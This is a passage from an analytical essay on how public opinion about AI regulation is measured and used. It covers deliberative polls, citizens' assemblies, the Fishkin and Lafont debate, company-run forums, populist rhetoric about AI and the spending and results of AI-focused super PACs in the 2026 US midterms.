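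Both summaries give no before-and-after figures for these findings, so they can't show whether support for safeguards rose. They suggest that rules can make people more willing to use AI. This forum may overlap with the one on wearables, because the wearables report attributes its final American figure to the "Industry-Wide Forum". If the same Americans took part in both, the forums shouldn't count as separate evidence about American opinion.

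In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab came closer to a real legislative dispute when it held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI Act, which regulated algorithms that help make decisions about such things as jobs, healthcare and housing. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab's summary of the poll, lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The summary doesn't include which opinions changed, so it isn't evidence for or against the idea that learning reduces support for rules.

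The Colorado sample is also very small, at 52 people. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 points, though changes in the same people's answers can be measured more precisely. The law has changed since participants discussed it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that legislators voted in May 2026 to repeal significant parts of it and delay the rest. The Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* describes what appears to be the replacement, which would still let people correct inaccurate data about themselves and ask for a human to review a decision.

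In November 2025, 40 citizens spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing and available to attend. A weighted lottery picked 40 of the 177 volunteers. People who placed themselves on the right made up 11% of survey respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the final 40, so the lottery partly corrected their under-representation among volunteers.

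In the survey, 70% wanted public authorities to keep AI development within strict limits and 12% disagreed. After four days, the assembly's members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, "ethical legislation" and labels to identify work made by humans. They also wanted to limit AI's ability to make decisions by itself, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master".

The members clearly still wanted rules after learning about AI, but the result can't show that learning made them want more rules. The 734 survey respondents agreed or disagreed with statements, while the 40 assembly members wrote proposals. People who spend four days drafting proposals for politicians are also likely to call for political action.

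The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) takes a cheaper approach that reaches more people. Respondents read a briefing on each proposal and judge arguments for and against it before answering, without meeting each other. CISSM, the university's centre for international and security studies, reports that 74% favoured making companies tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI systems that make decisions. A majority also found the main counterargument convincing, namely that the requirement would be government overreach and violate companies' privacy.

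Republicans (77%) and Democrats (76%) gave almost the same answers. But respondents didn't say what they thought before the briefing, so the survey shows only that support was high after people had read both sides.

These exercises give little support to the claim that people would want fewer rules if they knew more. The wearables forum suggests they would want more, and large majorities in Maryland's surveys supported regulation after reading objections to it. But only the wearables forum, which was about glasses rather than AI in general, clearly measured a change in people's views.

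### Talking to a chatbot instead

Few people will ever attend a deliberative poll, but many already discuss politics with AI models. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether these conversations change opinions in ways similar to deliberative polls. They took 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, and recruited 4,088 Americans to each talk with one of six models. A randomly chosen quarter talked about travel, and the rest discussed the proposals.

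The conversations averaged about ten minutes, yet 44% of those who discussed a proposal said they had changed their views. On the chatbot questions, individual answers moved by an average of 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after people talked to a model. This pattern did not appear among those who had talked about travel, so chatbot use alone doesn't explain it.

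This could mean that both methods expose people to the same good arguments. But both could also have the same blind spots, because AI models learn from much of the same writing that goes into a briefing. All six models had very similar effects on opinion, so a flaw they shared could mislead many people in the same direction. It also seems odd to ask a chatbot to help people decide how tightly to restrict chatbots, though the results were similar for questions about tax and voting.

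In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Republican and Democratic answers shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, but it didn't shrink after conversations with AI. Perhaps people moderate their views when they meet someone who disagrees with them, and talking to a model can't easily replace that meeting.

### From everyday uses to catastrophe

Most of these exercises were about uses of AI that participants could picture in their own lives, such as a stranger filming them or a computer rejecting their job application. Experts can tell people quite a lot about both. A group discussing whether to pause the development of more powerful AI would have much less information to rely on. Experts' estimates of the danger differ a thousandfold, so the choice of speakers might decide the result.

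The Harvard event recorded its audience's views on extinction before and after the discussion, but that audience wasn't a random sample, so the findings may not apply to the general public.

A deliberative poll could ask a random sample the Australian survey's question about a 1% risk of catastrophe, before and after they heard from and questioned experts who disagree. If half still refused the gamble afterwards, officials would have better reason to think those people were like Ben, who understood the risk and found it too high. If most changed their minds after learning how the experts reached their estimates, the original answers probably came more from mistakes like Cara's. The organisers would also need to give different groups different experts, to check that the answers didn't just depend on who was invited to speak.

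## Whether considered opinion should outrank poll answers

If researchers ran that deliberative poll and the participants ended up disagreeing with the rest of the public, officials would know both what most people say now and what most would probably say after receiving balanced information and discussing the issue. Political theorists call that second view "considered opinion" and disagree about whether governments should follow it.

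### Fishkin's case for following it

Fishkin thinks considered opinion should count for more than poll answers. Most people have little reason to study a policy, because one opinion among millions will hardly affect the outcome, so ordinary polls mostly collect reactions to headlines and soundbites. Officials who have only such polls must either follow people who haven't thought about the question or ignore the public. With a minipublic, a group of citizens chosen by lot to study and discuss an issue, they can follow considered opinion instead. Everyone has an equal chance of selection, so the group's conclusions should resemble those the whole public would reach if it did the same.

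In 2011, Japan was considering replacing its state pension system with individual investment accounts. In a deliberative poll that year, 69% of participants supported the change before deliberating and 29% supported it afterwards. Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, says they had realised that they would bear the investment risk themselves. He asks which majority a democracy should follow, and points out that nobody would convict a defendant on a vote held before the trial. He also argues that deliberation can reduce polarisation.

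The comparison with a trial is a good reason to prefer the later vote. But the law gives a jury authority to decide the case, and the main dispute is whether a minipublic should have any such authority.

### Lafont and the people outside the room

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, accepts that discussion improves opinions, but she objects on behalf of the people who didn't take part. She thinks citizens owe one another reasons for the laws they impose on each other. The participants in a minipublic have heard the reasons and may have changed their minds, but nobody has persuaded the people outside it. A government that follows the minipublic asks those people to obey conclusions whose reasons they have not accepted and may never have heard, which Lafont calls blind deference.

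*Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) describes a minipublic as both a mirror and a filter. Random selection makes it mirror the public, and discussion filters out hasty opinions. But the more discussion changes participants' views, the less those views resemble everyone else's. Participants who change their minds can no longer claim power on the grounds that they think like the public, and if they claim it because they are better informed, a panel of experts might deserve it more. Lafont warns that a minipublic with binding power could become the "ultimate usurper" of the people's voice.

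People who didn't take part might still trust the participants because they are ordinary citizens with no careers or donors to protect. Lafont agrees that this is a reason to think the participants are sincere, but it isn't a reason to expect them to share an outsider's values. Someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it advises the opposite. A random sample includes people who agree with each organization, and outsiders don't know in advance which side will win.

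In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) says people can defer on matters they know nothing about if they have reason to think the decision-maker shares their aims. By this standard, union members who rely on their union's economist are not deferring blindly.

### Replies and compromises

Some defenders of binding minipublics accuse Lafont of a double standard, because she accepts that courts can strike down laws even though judges represent the public less well than a random sample does. She replies that people can start a public argument by challenging a law in court, and that the court's reasons help the losing side try again. But an assembly could publish its reasons too, and the law could let citizens demand a new assembly. Lafont speaks well of assemblies that citizens can initiate.

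Fishkin's most ambitious reply is to let everyone deliberate. In 2004 he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the government would pay people to discuss public issues in small groups. This would largely answer Lafont's objection, but no country has done it, and Fishkin regards minipublics as the second-best option in the meantime.

A minipublic could also be purely advisory, leaving elected officials free to reject its conclusions. Fishkin worries that such exercises can become "mere talk". Lafont thinks campaigners can prevent that by using the results in public debate, as they already use lawsuits and newspaper articles. A minority could cite a minipublic that came to share its view, and a minipublic could alert people to an issue on which most have no opinion yet.

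Lafont also argues that when a minipublic agrees with the majority on a policy the government has not adopted, officials can no longer claim that people support it only because they don't understand it. In the dispute over AI polls, the industry would have to stop blaming ignorance if a minipublic still wanted stricter rules after hearing the industry's best arguments, and safety campaigners would have to explain why if it no longer wanted them.

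This works only if other people pay attention. Fishkin says that watching a minipublic on television does little to inform viewers. One compromise would be to require officials who reject a minipublic's advice to explain why publicly. Lafont mentions a version of this for the US Supreme Court but doesn't endorse it.

### A poll at 65% and an assembly at 40%

In a hypothetical case, a poll finds that 65% of a country's adults want a pause in training more powerful AI models. The legislature convenes a well-run assembly of 200 randomly chosen people. At the start, 130 of them (65%) want a pause, and at the end, 80 (40%) do.

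Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the poll and the assembly. The margin of error for a random sample of this size is about seven points, so support is below half even at the top of the range. The choice of speakers is a bigger worry, so the legislature could convene a second assembly with different experts to see whether support fell again.

If it did, then by Fishkin's argument the legislature should vote against the pause and explain the participants' reasons to the public. Legislators should also ask what the other 120 people wanted. If most of them had come to prefer mandatory safety tests, doing nothing would go against the assembly as well as the poll.

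Lafont would not let the assembly settle the matter. At least 50 of the 130 original supporters must have changed their minds. If nobody moved the other way, 80 of the 130, or 62%, still wanted a pause at the end. A supporter who wasn't invited could therefore reasonably think they would probably have kept their view. In the Japanese pension poll, by contrast, at least 58% of the original supporters must have changed their minds.

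But in *A militant defence of democracy* (Lafont, 2020), Lafont writes that legitimate decisions must respond to considered public opinion rather than to whatever people happen to think now. The public as a whole has to form that opinion, however. Her theory implies that legislators should publish the assembly's reasons, give both sides time to argue over them, and then vote, rather than simply obey the poll.

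If the two figures are swapped, so that 40% of the public and 65% of the assembly want a pause, Fishkin's answer changes and Lafont's doesn't:

| Approach | Poll 65%, assembly 40% | Poll 40%, assembly 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the poll | Pause | No pause |
| Fishkin | No pause | Pause |
| Lafont | Put the assembly's reasons to the public, then decide | Put the assembly's reasons to the public, then decide |

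If the legislature waits two years for a public debate to finish, there will be no pause during that time, whatever the debate's outcome. It could instead impose a temporary pause while the debate goes on, but it couldn't use Lafont's theory to decide whether to do so.

A government that follows the assembly against public opinion runs a different risk. Lafont argues that if a government informs a minipublic and bypasses everyone else, the issue stays unsettled and open to manipulation. At the next election, a party could promise to introduce the pause that 120 strangers had blocked, and most voters might never have heard the assembly's reasons for blocking it. The assembly's result is good evidence of what an informed public would want, but it can't replace persuading the actual public.

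### When companies run the exercise

The legislature in this example at least answers to voters, but technology companies have organised many of the real exercises on AI. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned.

In a speech reported in DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, which works on public deliberation, objected that the companies set the agenda and often leave out key questions. For example, Meta says its 2025 forum on AI agents asked how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. An earlier Meta forum discussed which principles should guide chatbots when giving advice, according to the news site Democracy Technologies. These questions assume that companies will offer the products. The answers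 may be sincere and useful, but they can't show whether the public wants companies to build more powerful products.

Chwalisz also objected that the results are only advisory. Lafont prefers advisory minipublics when the alternative is to bypass voters. But although voters can remove a legislator who ignores good advice, they can't remove Meta's executives.

She also complained about digital-only formats, narrow samples, unclear impact and the exclusion of people who know nothing about AI. Excluding those people would be a serious flaw in any attempt to find out what an uninformed public would think after learning more. The online format is easier to defend, because including people from several countries costs less online.

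The organisers argue that the public should have some influence on decisions that companies are already making. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* warns that companies may otherwise overlook ordinary people's concerns in pursuit of competition and profit. CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* says the 2025 forum was meant for decisions with difficult trade-offs, and it promised to publish the findings. Publication is an advantage because outsiders can compare what participants wanted with what the companies later did.

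Chwalisz asked whether such exercises could ever provide genuine oversight or were "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking", though she called them important building blocks. Government sponsorship doesn't remove this problem. Critics say citizen panels that the European Commission and the Belgian government ran in 2023 and 2024 served to build support for existing technology policy. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* suggests alternatives, including an independent global assembly and citizen reviews of AI summits.

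### How much power the public gets

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale, called the "democracy levels" framework, for judging how much power a company or government has handed over. The paper illustrates it with rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people. The table applies the framework to a company.

| Level | Role of the public process | Example |
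|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes the rules alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | The company chooses the question and interprets the public's recommendations |
| 2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect by default | The public's rules apply unless the company amends or vetoes them under a procedure set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must apply the rules if they are feasible |
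| 4 | Starts automatically under agreed conditions | A new binding process begins whenever the company is about to deploy a model |
| 5 | Also controls when and how such processes happen | The public process can change what triggers a new round |

Meta's forums appear to belong at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues don't think a higher level is always better, because a badly informed or unrepresentative group could bind a company to a bad decision. They would also assess how good the process is, whether the company can commit to the result, and whether the public trusts it.

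Each level applies to one area of decision. A company could reach level 3 by letting a panel choose the colour of the recording light on its AI glasses, while its executives alone decided which models to train. A level therefore means little unless we know what the panel was allowed to decide.

Lafont's objection to binding power seems weaker when a panel overrules a company than when it overrules a legislature, because nobody elected Meta's executives. However, two of the framework's authors work at Meta, and the paper tells companies that using democratic processes would cost them much less than complying with regulation after the fact. Legislators should be wary if a company offers a panel as a substitute for a law.

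### AI summaries of what the public wants

AI could help many more people take part. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, imagine a system that asks people to explain their views in their own words, shows them opposing arguments, and summarises where they agree and disagree. People could then raise issues that a sponsor had left out. But whoever supplied the AI might still influence the result, and Revel works at Meta.

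Revel and Pénigaud think AI summaries of public opinion should inform decisions but never bind anyone. They argue that there is no single "will of the people" for an AI to discover, only more or less reasonable descriptions of what people want. Anyone can understand a count of votes, but nobody can easily check that an AI gave each person's statement equal weight. Voters also can't hold an AI accountable for its mistakes. If people obeyed it because it seemed wiser than they were, they would be deferring blindly, which Lafont warns against.

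Even a non-binding summary can do harm, because officials may read nothing else. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) warns that AI summaries can exaggerate agreement and lose unusual views. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which raise the plan's effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might reduce those 200 comments to "community impact" or leave them out.

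Weinberg suggests showing participants how the AI classified their comments and letting them report mistakes. Officials could also read some of them themselves. If they picked 200 of the 10,000 comments at random, they would have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one about the neighbourhood.

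## Appeals to the people against technology elites

Politicians and campaigners also summarise what the public wants, usually in a single sentence. When they contrast the public's wishes with those of a rich and powerful few, critics tend to call them populists, though they often don't meet political scientists' definitions of the term.

### Three claims about the people

The political scientist Cas Mudde proposed one of the most widely used definitions of populism in 2004. In his definition, populists divide society into a pure people and a corrupt elite, treat each group as if its members all wanted the same thing, and hold that politics should carry out the people's general will.

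In *What Is Populism?* (2016), the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller added the stricter condition that populists claim they alone represent the people. They treat anyone who opposes them as part of the elite or as not really one of the people. One of his examples is Nigel Farage, who called the 2016 vote to leave the European Union a victory for "real people", implying that the 48% who voted to stay were not real people.

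Three claims about AI can sound alike:

1. The majority claim: most people favour this policy.
2. The neglect claim: powerful people are ignoring the majority.
3. The exclusive claim: only we speak for the real people.

A poll can test the majority claim. The neglect claim is harder to test, as the dispute over Gilens's data showed, but evidence can count against it. No poll could refute the exclusive claim, because it defines "the real people" to exclude anyone who disagrees.

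Only the exclusive claim is populist in Müller's sense. Mudde's definition also covers the neglect claim when the speaker treats the people as uniformly good and the elite as uniformly corrupt.

### Whether populism helps or harms democracy

Defenders of populism argue that it corrects governments that have stopped responding to voters. If the main parties, their donors and their advisers all agree on something, voters who disagree have nobody to vote for until an outsider takes up their complaint. The American People's Party of the 1890s, whose members called themselves Populists, demanded a graduated income tax and the direct election of senators. Constitutional amendments ratified in 1913 made both possible.

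But Müller argues that the People's Party wasn't populist in his sense, because it didn't claim to be the people's only voice. Its record is therefore evidence that challenging elites can help, but not that claiming to be the people's only voice does.

AI may offer a recent example of politicians responding to public anger. According to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), the Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo noticed that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres as the November 2026 election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public resistance, but had not seen either governor's private polling.

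Critics argue that populism damages pluralism, the acceptance that citizens legitimately disagree. In the AP-NORC poll, 35% of adults thought the pace of AI was about right or too slow. A campaigner who dismisses these people as dupes of the industry has no reason to compromise with them or accept losing a vote to them. Müller warns that populists who lose elections often say the system was rigged, because they believe "the real people" could not have voted against them.

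People can also stop treating opponents as legitimate without any politician telling them to. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* reports that in April 2026 someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a possible data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Police had arrested nobody when the article appeared, so the case can't show that political speeches lead to violence. But if councillors are afraid to support a data centre, residents who want one lose their representation.

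### What each side has said

The journalist Jasmine Sun, quoted in The New Republic, defines AI populism as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted" that billionaires push on an unwilling public. This view accuses elites of neglecting the public, but someone could hold it and still accept that other people speak for the public too.

Republican critics of technology companies have made different kinds of claims. In a September 2025 speech, Senator Josh Hawley argued that AI, as it was developing, worked against the working man and would put a rich and powerful elite in charge. This is a neglect claim, and it comes close to Mudde's definition because it contrasts workers with an elite. Hawley also said that Americanism could not coexist with the "transhumanist" revolution, meaning the project of using technology to surpass human limits. This is closer to the exclusive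 claim because it suggests that the project's supporters have put themselves outside the nation's tradition.

Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, calls himself a populist. In October 2025 he signed a statement on superintelligence, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. But the statement is not populist by either definition. It asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Someone who thought only the people's will mattered would have no reason to give scientists a veto.

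When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, he said it would give democracy a chance to catch up and help ensure that AI benefited everyone, not just the richest 1%. He was claiming that the public's interests were being neglected, and his appeal to democracy left room for the public to decide against him later. The AI Now Institute similarly urges campaigners to connect AI with movements "fighting for economic populism and against tech oligarchy". Although it uses the word "populism", the institute is calling for a coalition against concentrated power and doesn't claim that only this coalition represents the public.

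Campaigners and journalists who cite polls mostly claim that most people share a view. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* says that AI would be "losing in a landslide" if it were a candidate, and cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which over 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, goes further and calls people "angry, and united". Describing a majority as a united people makes it easy to forget those who disagree or are unsure.

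Opponents of regulation also appeal to the people. David Sacks's charge that wealthy donors manufactured public distrust of AI makes billionaires the villains, as Sun's definition does. His charge is about where opinions came from, and evidence can count against it, so it isn't the exclusive claim. But it resembles a habit Müller describes, in which populists answer an unwelcome majority by appealing to what the people would really think.

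Build American AI, the industry-backed group, advertises a list of more than 500,000 supporters, or up to about one American adult in 500. The news site Transformer reports that the group spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit them. The supporters may be sincere, but a list of people who responded to advertisements is not evidence of what most people want.

None of these statements makes the exclusive claim outright, though Hawley's remark about Americanism comes close. Most are accusations that somebody powerful is ignoring or misleading the public, which pluralists can make too.

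### Rival campaign groups in the 2026 midterms

In November 2026 both sides could test their claims about the public in an election. They fought it partly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited money on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts the spending of AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, using Transformer's tracker. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives $79 million from a different tracker.

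| Groups | Main backers | What they want | General election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with his wife Anna | Light regulation under one national law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races that Gage counts |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding safety rules for frontier AI | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
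| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All the candidates they targeted lost |

By Gage's figures, the groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. That makes it harder to describe the outcome as ordinary people defeating AI money. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, so an AI company was helping to fund the campaign against a network financed by investors and an OpenAI executive.

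The most expensive fight between the two networks came in June, in a Democratic primary for a U.S. House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected safety rules, though Leading the Future could call it a victory.

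Overall win rates can also mislead. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*, White (2026) reports that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, boasted of backing winners in about 92% of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Stan reports that Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

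Gage gives the record of the two groups in the table's last row as "11 for 11", which counts the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

Party explains most of the other results too. In one Florida district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. Hashim (2026) says in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the safety groups "won big", but this fits Public First's Democrats much better than its Republicans. If voters had chosen candidates for their views on AI safety, the Republicans it backed should have done better.

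### Whether AI decided votes

Analysts disagree about AI's influence partly because they rely on different survey questions. Before the election, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that under 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote when a New York Times/Siena poll let them answer freely. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI had come last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%.

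In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) treats this as evidence that the issue mattered greatly. It adds that voters mainly worry that data centres will raise electricity prices, and that anger over those prices feeds wider anger about the cost of living.

All of these figures can be right, because a voter can name only one issue as the most important but can call any number major. Someone might rank rent first, healthcare second and data centres fifth, and call all three major factors. Even then, data centres may not have changed the vote, since a person who always votes Democratic may just have had another reason to do so.

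Brad Carson of Public First defends campaigning on AI by arguing that a small group of voters who care intensely could still decide close races. If AI is the top issue for 3% of voters, and it moves them from an even split to two to one for the Democrats, the Democratic margin grows by one percentage point. That would be enough to decide a very tight race but not to explain a landslide. Unlike the argument campaigners make from polls, Carson's depends on how strongly a minority feels, not on how many people agree.

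Campaigns treated the issue as important. Hashim and colleagues found that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its public messaging guidance for almost half of the key battleground races. Yet Reason notes that Democrats who advertised about data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans may have neutralised the issue by turning against data centres too. Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to run these ads.

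Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the lawmakers most in favour of speeding up AI were the most likely to lose. It had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were "boosters". Those numbers mean little without the share of boosters among the House Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also close to 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other House Republicans.

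WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, says that many factors drove the results and that AI "stood out as a newly prominent issue". Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Hashim thinks AI did not decide votes outside some local contests. Both views can be right, since an issue can be prominent without being decisive, and they seem to fit the evidence better than Newsweek's view.

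### What an election can tell a government

Election winners often say that voters have given them a mandate for their policies. Robert Dahl objected in 1990 that an American presidential election can't show which policies voters supported, because each person casts one vote on a bundle of them.

The problem can be worse than vagueness. Suppose party A wants stricter AI rules, higher taxes on the rich and more spending on healthcare. Party B opposes all three, and people vote for the party they agree with on most issues:

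| Share of voters | Agree on AI | Agree on taxes | Agree on healthcare | Vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | A | A | A |
| 20% | A | B | B | B |
| 20% | B | A | B | B |
| 20% | B | B | A | B |
| Result | 60% for A | 60% for A | 60% for A | 60% for B |

Party B wins easily, although on each issue 60% of voters disagree with it. If it claimed a mandate against AI rules, the election result would seem to support the claim, but a poll would correctly show that most voters disagree. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox, after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties.

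American voters in 2026 who wanted tougher AI safety tests also could not reliably express that by choosing a party. Newsweek's average ratings of Republicans and Democrats in Congress were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres.

Ballot measures avoid the bundling problem because each covers a single issue. Voters approved 27 local measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The industry's position won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democrats and Republicans voted in the places that passed restrictions.

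These decisions had real consequences, so they are better evidence of what those communities would refuse than a poll would be. However, the communities were not a random sample, and almost 20 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. People may also vote against a data centre because of its noise or water use without having any view on frontier AI. Mamo was wary of treating this opposition as a national mandate, since some areas want the economic development.

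Polls can help explain what an election leaves unclear. When Buchanan's firm asked voters which industries the Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. So a voter who barely thought about AI on election day may still have wanted the winners to regulate it.

An election gives the winners the authority to pass laws, which no poll can do. Hashim expects the new Congress to use that authority to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models, though President Trump would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto. Democrats can fairly say that voters elected them to make such decisions, but they would need other evidence to say that voters chose this particular policy. Polls that ask directly about testing are more relevant to that claim than the number of seats Democrats won.

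### Why a minipublic may not satisfy populists

Political scientist Yanina Welp argues in *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism* (Welp, 2026) that minipublics can neither restore trust nor stop populism, so governments should not rely on them to answer populist anger.

There are good reasons to agree. Someone who believes that the people already have a single will sees no need for an assembly of 200 people to discover it. If the members reach a different conclusion after hearing from experts, a populist can say that the elite has captured them too. People who distrust the government also have little reason to trust an assembly if the government chose its question and speakers. Lafont's objection applies as well, since nearly everyone who feels ignored will still have no seat in the assembly.

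A minipublic could still weaken the claim that one side alone speaks for the people by showing ordinary people disagreeing in good faith. It may do more if a referendum follows. In 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 people in Ireland recommended replacing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum the following year. Because the voters made the final decision, the losing side could not say that the assembly had decided for the whole country.

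A referendum on AI would need a question that voters could answer, such as whether companies must pass independent safety tests before releasing their most powerful models. The United States has no national referendums, but many states hold their own. A state referendum still would not satisfy someone who believes that the real people can never lose.
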